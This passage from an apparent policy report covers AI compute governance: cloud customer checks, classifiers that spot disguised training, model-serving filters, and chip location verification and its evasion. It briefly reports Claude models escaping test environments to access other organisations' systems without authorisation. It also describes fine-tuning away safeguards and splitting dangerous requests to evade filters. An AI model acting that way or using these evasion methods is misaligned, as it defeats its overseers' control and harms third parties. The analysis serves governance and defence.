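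Ansari considers reused counters the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat, because they were built for debugging and the firmware can access them. They could be good enough for domestic regulation, where providers mostly cooperate and a large effort to tamper with chips would be hard to hide. For agreements between states, Ansari prefers an enclosed guarantee processor.

### How ready the hardware is

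Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing computing hardware and gives different versions of several mechanisms different ratings. Mechanisms rated deployable already exist as working prototypes or products. Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that need research are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear path to being built.

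| Rating | Mechanisms in the chip | Mechanisms outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable | None | Cloud records, workload classification, power monitoring, inspections, export controls, cutting off cloud customers, reporting rules |
| Near term | Attestation with commercial TEEs, location checks in software | Customer identity checks, chip registries, supply-chain controls, external limits on networking |
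| Needs research | FLOP metering, attestation of whole workloads, FlexHEG claims, licences enforced in hardware, off-switches | Proofs of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | Built-in limits on networking, training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | None |

Everything that Ansari rates as deployable works without changing the chip. Metering and hardware off-switches, which would matter most for a treaty, still need research. Ansari chose the lower rating whenever sources disagreed, so the ratings are cautious. Newer work with groups of accelerators may already justify a higher rating for TEEs, but attesting to what one server has loaded is still very different from attesting to a whole training run.

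Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take about 4 more years to spread widely enough. If the firms started at the beginning of 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in FlexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. With the same starting date, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. They had hoped FlexHEGs would be deployed at scale by 2027, before companies finished building the next large data centres.

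The prototypes so far test parts of the idea. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Lucid plans to build prototypes of its control module and network card and install them in a working cluster, which should provide better evidence about retrofitted hardware. *WADJET* (2026) addresses the related problem of authorising whole jobs, on accelerators built from reprogrammable chips. OpenTitan, Caliptra and other projects have produced open designs for security chips that a guarantee processor could use, and some Chromebooks already contain such components.

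IFP proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype and demonstrate it in a realistic setting. On Ansari's scale, this would move the technology from needing research to near-term. Chip makers would still have to turn the prototype into a product.

Retrofitted parts and new firmware could arrive sooner, but new firmware usually needs the chip maker's signature, so it depends on that firm's cooperation. An external interlock, by contrast, could work with accelerators from different manufacturers, including those of a country that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. That compatibility could become more important because, as Ansari notes, rules built into the chip depend on a few firms continuing to dominate production, and China is investing heavily in making its own chips.

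## Placing the duty on cloud providers and on those who deploy models

Chips with built-in rules could take until the 2030s to become common, but cloud providers could start checking their customers now. They already know who pays for each machine, how long the customer uses it and how it connects to other machines. Firms that deploy models know what each model is for and often who is using it. A chip can't distinguish a model tutoring a chemistry student from one helping someone make a weapon, because the arithmetic looks much the same. Providers and deployers are also companies already subject to the law, so a court can fine them or order them to hand over records.

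The drawback is that most of the evidence at this level consists of the firms' own records, and outsiders can check only some of them.

### Knowing the customer

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's checks into verifying customers' identities, classifying their workloads and accounting for the computation they use. The identity checks have a precedent in banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require the same of firms that rent out large amounts of AI computing power.

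Under this scheme, the provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer was renting it to anyone else. It would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose funding had no clear source or who wanted far more computing power than leading models usually need.

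These duties would begin at a threshold set in FLOP, which providers can estimate from their bills because they charge by the chip-hour (one accelerator for one hour). An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes at least 28 million chip-hours, or 20,000 accelerators for 58 days. At a more realistic 40% of top speed, it takes about 70 million chip-hours. The provider may not know how efficiently the customer's software runs, so it would have to use the 28 million figure to avoid missing runs that reach the threshold. Even then, it could miss runs that use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast.

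Renting also gives the provider a simple means of enforcement, because it can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip.

A customer's stated purpose is much harder to check than its name. Some providers even sell confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to hide the customer's data from the provider. Egan and Heim suggest starting with what the provider knows from the order, such as the type of cluster, the connections between its accelerators and the number of chip-hours.

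A regulator could check whether a provider's records account for all its chip-hours. A provider with 10,000 accelerators has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the hours it rented out, used itself and left idle should add up to that total. The regulator could compare the rented hours with customers' payments and the idle hours with electricity use. It would still have to trust the provider's count of its accelerators or inspect the site. A front company with genuine papers could also pass the identity check.

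Banking history suggests that such rules need penalties. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000 in 1985, though customers also became more evasive.

### Telling training from other work

Providers can't tell from chip-hours whether a customer is training a model or serving one, so they would also need to classify the work. Ansari reports that classifiers built on data from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the accelerators and their memory were. But this result applies to cooperative users, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying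 to evade them.

Two research teams have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the GPU's built-in counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. These counters don't expose the customer's code or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguises for training and retrained their classifier on each new batch. Some disguises kept the GPU's activity low, some mixed training with inference, and others imitated cryptocurrency mining.

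The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a family of disguises left out of its training, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% if they included attackers who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The worst result was 43%, against an attacker with inside knowledge who trained only a small set of added weights between stretches of ordinary inference.

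The classifier raised false alarms on about 3% of the samples of work other than training. If only 1% of a provider's jobs were training, roughly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. This is a smaller problem than the figure suggests, because the provider might respond to an alarm only by questioning the customer, and a large training run lasts for weeks, which gives the classifier many chances to detect it.

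Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on at most eight GPUs in one machine, not on clusters of thousands. They expect larger runs to be harder to hide, because GPUs that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. In their tests, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs.

A provider can rely on these counters if the customer controls only its own programs. They are much less useful to a regulator who suspects the provider, since whoever controls the machine can forge the readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a probe that a regulator could own, clamped around the power cables of a single H200. Using five-second recordings of the current, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models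 that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly by a short, deep dip in power that can occur when the GPU updates the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception was again the training of a small set of added weights between stretches of inference, which it detected only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade detection more often. The probe also requires access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site, which removes much of the convenience of relying on cloud records.

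### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US government added a version of these customer checks to its export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they had been renting time on them in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 16 November (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). It took effect three days later (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

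The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. A company that rented slightly fewer for a year and ran them at 40% of peak speed could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

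A supplier must be able to show BIS how the data centre it sells to screens the people who rent from it, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that an operator that later starts serving the listed companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an exception for computing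 power used only to recommend products or content, but anyone relying on it has to file with BIS.

Apart from this exception, the rule concerns who uses the computing power, not what they do with it, so nobody has to classify workloads. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and its legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, but the bill has not become law.

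BIS can demand ownership records and screening files, but these can't establish where the chips are or who is really using them. Finding out can take much more work, as the case of Megaspeed shows. US authorities are investigating whether this Singapore-based company, which rents out Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, diverted chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records the following year and then sent agents for on-site checks with Singapore's police.

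Checks inside China would be harder still. Under a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), a licence to sell certain advanced chips to a Chinese buyer requires the buyer to screen its users and block unauthorised remote access. American officials would have to rely largely on the buyer's account of how it does this.

### Split jobs and private data centres

A customer can try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work. For example, a company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could rent a fifth of the computing power from each of five providers under different names. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, people split larger transactions into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made this a crime.

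Egan and Heim propose that providers share information so that they can link accounts with the same beneficial owners. They warn that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so the government would have to say what sharing is allowed. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that providers can detect training split between them, but only if each can recognise training on its own machines.

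The customer also has to keep the parts of a divided run synchronised. For a model with 100 billion weights, each full exchange of 16-bit values is about 200 gigabytes. Compression and less frequent exchanges can reduce the traffic considerably, but providers could still look for regular transfers between sites. The November rule partly accounts for divided runs by adding up the capacity of data centres that share workloads. A Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected operators for separate jobs, each below the limit.

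Companies that own their data centres present a bigger problem, because no cloud provider is there to report on them. Egan and Heim suggest that the duties could extend to large companies' in-house computing, but a company would then be reporting on itself. From chip makers' sales records, a regulator could establish how many accelerators the company had bought and therefore how many chip-hours it had to explain. To learn what the machines did in those hours, the regulator would need other evidence, such as re-runs or power readings.

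Even an independent provider may not be neutral between rival states. A Chinese cloud company answers to the Chinese government, so an American inspector would have little reason to accept its records without further evidence, and the same is true in reverse.

### Safeguards around a served model

The firm that serves a model can control how people use it, even if another company owns the machines. Typically, one small model screens each request before the main model receives it, and another screens each answer before it reaches the user. The firm also instructs the main model to refuse certain requests and limits how many requests each account can make.

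Access tiers let the firm apply different rules to different users. It might apply strict filters to anonymous users but let a research laboratory that has proved its identity ask detailed questions about pathogens. Logs help the firm detect misuse that no single request reveals, such as a user asking for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time.

Some deployers also let customers fine-tune a model, which can undo its safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. The deployer can screen customers' examples and test the altered model before putting it into service.

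An outsider can test the filters by posing as an ordinary customer and sending forbidden requests. If the filters block all 3,000 requests chosen at random from one category, the outsider can be 95% confident that they let through fewer than one in a thousand requests in that category. But an attacker will look for categories the test didn't cover, and even if only one request in a thousand gets through, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 answers.

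These tests also can't show whether the same filters apply to every customer, or to the company's own staff, who may use a model long before its release. An auditor working inside the company could read the code and examine the logs. If the company had committed to hashes of its logs while writing them, as in recomputation, the auditor could detect later changes, but would still have to trust the company not to have left requests out.

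### The White House commitments

Several American companies have promised outside audits. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor is to assess the monitoring independently, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee the process.

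The accord also commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this commitment to recent incidents, including four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

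At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Outsiders should be able to confirm in January whether each company has named an auditor, but they will have to trust the company and the auditor about what the audit covered. An auditor with full access could still find much that outside tests would miss.

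A board committee can also have little effect. The newsletter thezvi argues that OpenAI already had one, which either did not receive the relevant information or failed to act on it. It calls the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set safety standards more promising, since White House backing makes the government less likely to sue them under antitrust law for doing so.

### Publishing what the servers run

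With an audit, users have to trust the auditor. Some companies have tried to let users' own devices check the servers instead. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that nobody, including its own staff, can read the requests on these servers, and that the servers keep no user data after answering.

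The system combines attestation with a public record:

1. Apple enters a hash of each software version in a public log. It can add entries, but others could detect an attempt to change or remove one.
2. It publishes the software itself, so that researchers can look for hidden functions or security holes.
3. Each server attests to the software it is running.
4. The user's phone encrypts a request so that only servers with software in the log can read it.

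With ordinary attestation alone, a company could show auditors one program and run another for a few selected customers. Under Apple's design, phones would not send requests to the second program unless Apple had entered it in the log, where researchers could find it.

Users still depend heavily on Apple, which designs the server chips, certifies their keys and writes the phone software that checks the log. To reduce this dependence, Apple has an outside observer monitor part of its hardware checks and has published the source code of some important components. It also offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

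A deployer could use a similar system to prove that an approved model and filter handled every request from its customers' devices. However, publishing the filter would make it easier to evade. Privacy would also make misuse harder to detect, because a company that can't read or keep requests can't notice when someone spreads a dangerous task over many of them. Like other attestation, the system would offer no evidence about training elsewhere in the company.

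### Weights that anyone can download

None of these safeguards applies to an open model that someone runs at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed models on consumer hardware. The paper also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards this way takes far too little computation to qualify.

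The largest open models are still difficult to run privately. A model with a trillion weights takes 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, which is more than six H100s can hold in memory. Many people will therefore use a hosting company, which can apply filters and keep logs. But a know-your-customer scheme aimed at training would not detect someone who rented a server and ran the model themselves, because eight H100s running for a year use only about 70,000 chip-hours, or 0.25% of the 28 million in the earlier example.

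*The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that businesses that deploy modified models can still be liable for harm under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. This liability gives a company with customers and assets a reason to keep a model's safeguards, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous user.

Developers can also test a model before releasing its weights, including by trying to remove its safeguards. This is the last chance to withhold the model, because nobody can recall copies after release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* supports such tests but opposes broad restrictions on release, arguing that these would push users towards offshore services and unmonitored tools. It favours building safeguards into hardware instead, though that would not help with computers people already own.

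The November rule does not restrict open weights either. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had included a control on exporting model weights. BIS had already said it would not enforce that control.

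## Verifying where a chip is

Governments could check where each chip is to find those that never reached the data centre their buyer named. A cloud provider's records don't help with such chips. Checking a chip's location is much simpler than checking what it is computing, and it is the hardware-based guarantee closest to becoming law. Location verification combines a secret key in the chip, the time a signal takes to cross a network, and a legal duty on the companies that export chips.

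The immediate aim of verifying a chip's location is to catch smugglers. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and someone can divert it at each sale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because researchers extrapolate from the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, and they don't know whether those schemes make up half of all smuggling or a tenth, which would change the total fivefold.

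### What a fast reply proves

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the signed reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early report on the idea from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

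Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its challenge, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign the reply.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

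The owner can always make a reply slower, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore proves very little. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km. It could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor at the end of a congested line. This means a regulator can't use the method to prove that a chip is in China. An honest owner can use it to prove that a chip is not in China, which is the purpose CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gives for it.

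A smuggler's easiest way around a location check is to keep the chip from replying. The regulator therefore needs a registry of where each chip should be and a rule that requires someone to explain a missing reply. Even then, a missing reply is only a reason to investigate, since the chip might be broken, switched off or not yet installed.

Several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes methods that convert each delay into an estimated distance and calculate the chip's most likely position. These methods should work well if the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner could shift the estimate by adding different delays to different replies. Using the overlap of the circles is less precise but safer, because extra delay only makes the overlap larger.

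A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China in a straight line, so a landmark there would need to receive the chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. Signing the reply could take the chip much of that time. The regulator could subtract the signing time, but would have to be sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

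The equipment is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The higher figure would pay for 500 servers. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100.

### How a smuggler could defeat the timing

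Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre or other fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would fool a regulator who estimated distances from ordinary internet delays. If detours limited typical traffic to 100 km per millisecond, a chip on a direct line could be twice as far away as the regulator's estimate.

A regulator who uses the physical limit avoids this mistake, but has to choose the right one. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 km away. The choice of limit makes no difference in the Johor example, because even Hainan, the island off China's south coast, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

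Two other attacks don't depend on speed. Someone who controlled a landmark could report false times. A smuggler could also extract a chip's key and put it in a small device in Johor. The device could answer every challenge while the chip worked in Shenzhen, because a fast reply shows only where the key is. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

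The method also can't locate chips before they are installed, because a chip in a crate can't answer a challenge. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. The registry would eventually show that these chips had never reported from their declared site, but by then the shell company might have disappeared. American officials have tried to cover some of this gap with ordinary trackers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that they hid trackers in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert.

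### Inspections, returned chips and sworn declarations

The most thorough comparison of the alternatives is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that they had considered physical inspections, video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including GPS. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

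The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying conditions to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect for the money spent. Inspections did not beat timed replies in any of them. CSET calls the cost of a timing system "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. The researchers expect timing to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

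Inspections work on any chip, even one that is switched off, but people can stage them. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, took the place of machines already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check that the equipment works, and note that a signed reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than its serial number. The two methods CSET prefers would then support each other, since the inspector can see the machine and the signature shows that it contains a genuine chip, as long as nobody has copied the key.

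Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic than CSET about having owners send chips in. A regulator would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They argue that this would add little to a data centre's normal work, citing a study in which operators replaced about 0.45% of their GPUs a year, or nine in every 2,000. But so few requests would reliably find only large diversions. If an owner had diverted half of its 2,000 chips, nine requests would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted 5%, the chance would be only 37%, and raising it to 95% would take about 60 requests. A smuggler might also send in a different chip with a forged label.

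A sworn declaration costs even less. The company signs a statement that its chips are where they should be, and prosecutors can charge it if the statement is false. This gives a large firm with American assets a good reason to be careful, but it would hardly deter a shell company whose owners plan to close it after one shipment. The declaration also gives the regulator no independent evidence, so someone still has to discover any lie another way.

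### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, American lawmakers from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department would also have had to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked.

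That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification, while industry groups wrote to Congress objecting to "burdensome" tracking requirements. China objected too. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* quotes the title of the reply by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber: "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that no secret backdoor is good, because every one is a dangerous vulnerability.

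Supporters of the bill replied that it required nothing of the kind. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Locating a chip by timing its reply needs neither, and it doesn't expose the customer's data. A Chinese buyer could still object that the chip would be replying to servers under American control, and that a clause in an American law can't prove what else is inside the chip.

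In December 2025, reports emerged that Nvidia had built its own location feature. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the feature would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with the company's servers, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

Even so, in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. Nvidia is a member of the association. In a letter that Senator Cotton's office (2026) published on 20 March, the bill's lead sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but still asked the Commerce Secretary to start on some of the measures before the bill passed. Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0,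 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The revised bill was slower and more flexible, giving the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days and listing "periodic on-site audits" among the mechanisms it could accept, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The committee did strengthen the bill in one way, by requiring companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, even without positive evidence of smuggling. This suits timed replies well, because a smuggled chip would usually produce only a missing or slow reply.

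The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the work would need ten more government employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write the rules and process licences, but they could hardly also inspect data centres around the world, so exporters or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking.

On 12 November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately accepted that the measures were possible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing the reaction of the company's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. One lawmaker's memory of a conversation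 would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia was already pitching its cloud partners a product that did much of what the measures called for.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia offers the product, Fleet Intelligence, mainly for data centres to monitor the health of their chips. Nvidia says an open-source program on each server collects readings but can't change anything. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the program also obtains signed evidence from the chip, daily or on demand, and Nvidia's servers check it. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets the monitoring but not the signed evidence. This gap is significant because American prosecutors have described a single $160 million operation to smuggle H100s and H200s.

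Nvidia has gradually made the software less optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud firms in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them better access to its chips. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

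According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how the audits would establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia announced no penalties for customers who refuse.

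The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It doesn't show that the software would work if an owner tried to falsify a chip's location, and a company set up to resell chips would have no reason to install it. Nvidia also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it can no longer supply a customer caught smuggling. To avoid this conflict, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the government run the landmarks.

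The bill is now close to passing. The journalist Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the annual defence package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but they have done so every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. The department's choice between them will matter a lot, because inventory software is one of the methods CSET found insecure. If the bill still includes the committee's deadline, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

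### What a location leaves unknown

A chip can stay where its owner declared it and still be used for forbidden work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's reply to the landmark would be the same in either case. The November rule on remote access addresses who is using the chip, but it relies on the data centre's records.

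Infobae reports that the bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it, and Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Without that requirement, officials can investigate the seller, prosecute anyone within reach and refuse further exports, but the chip keeps running in China.

For an agreement on AI development, location checks would be most useful for narrowing the search for hidden chips. Suppose a regulator knows from sales records that companies in a country have bought a million H100s, and location checks confirm that 950,000 of them are near their declared sites. Inspectors then have 50,000 left to find. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about six days.

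## Can hardware be trusted against its owner and between rivals?

A key stolen from a chip would defeat attestation reports, signed operation counts and location checks. Supporters of on-chip guarantees therefore need a chip that can keep secrets from the company that owns it. For a chip to support a treaty, each side must also believe that the chip's maker has not hidden anything in it to benefit the other side. Supporters of minimal mechanisms would rather not depend on the chip's ability to keep secrets or on trust in its maker.

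### What an owner can do with $1,000

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the trusted execution environments in current server processors. The attack requires control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory modules, and a server's owner has both. An earlier estimate put the equipment cost at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

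The attack defeated guarantees from three chip makers. On an Intel machine with a fully trusted, up-to-date status, the researchers extracted a key that let them sign attestation reports for any software, even if it ran with no protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Nvidia's scheme relies on the main processor's protected environment, so once they could forge the processor's report, they could pass off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own without breaking into the accelerator. Two similar attacks from the preceding weeks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

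The company in the data-centre example could not use one stolen key to forge reports for its whole site. As Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), the chip maker's certificate ties the key to one processor's identity, so a Verifier with a list of the site's processors would notice thousands of servers using the same identity. A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At 15 minutes each, attacking them all would take about 3,100 hours, or eight weeks for ten people. The company could easily afford that, but any of those people might reveal the scheme.

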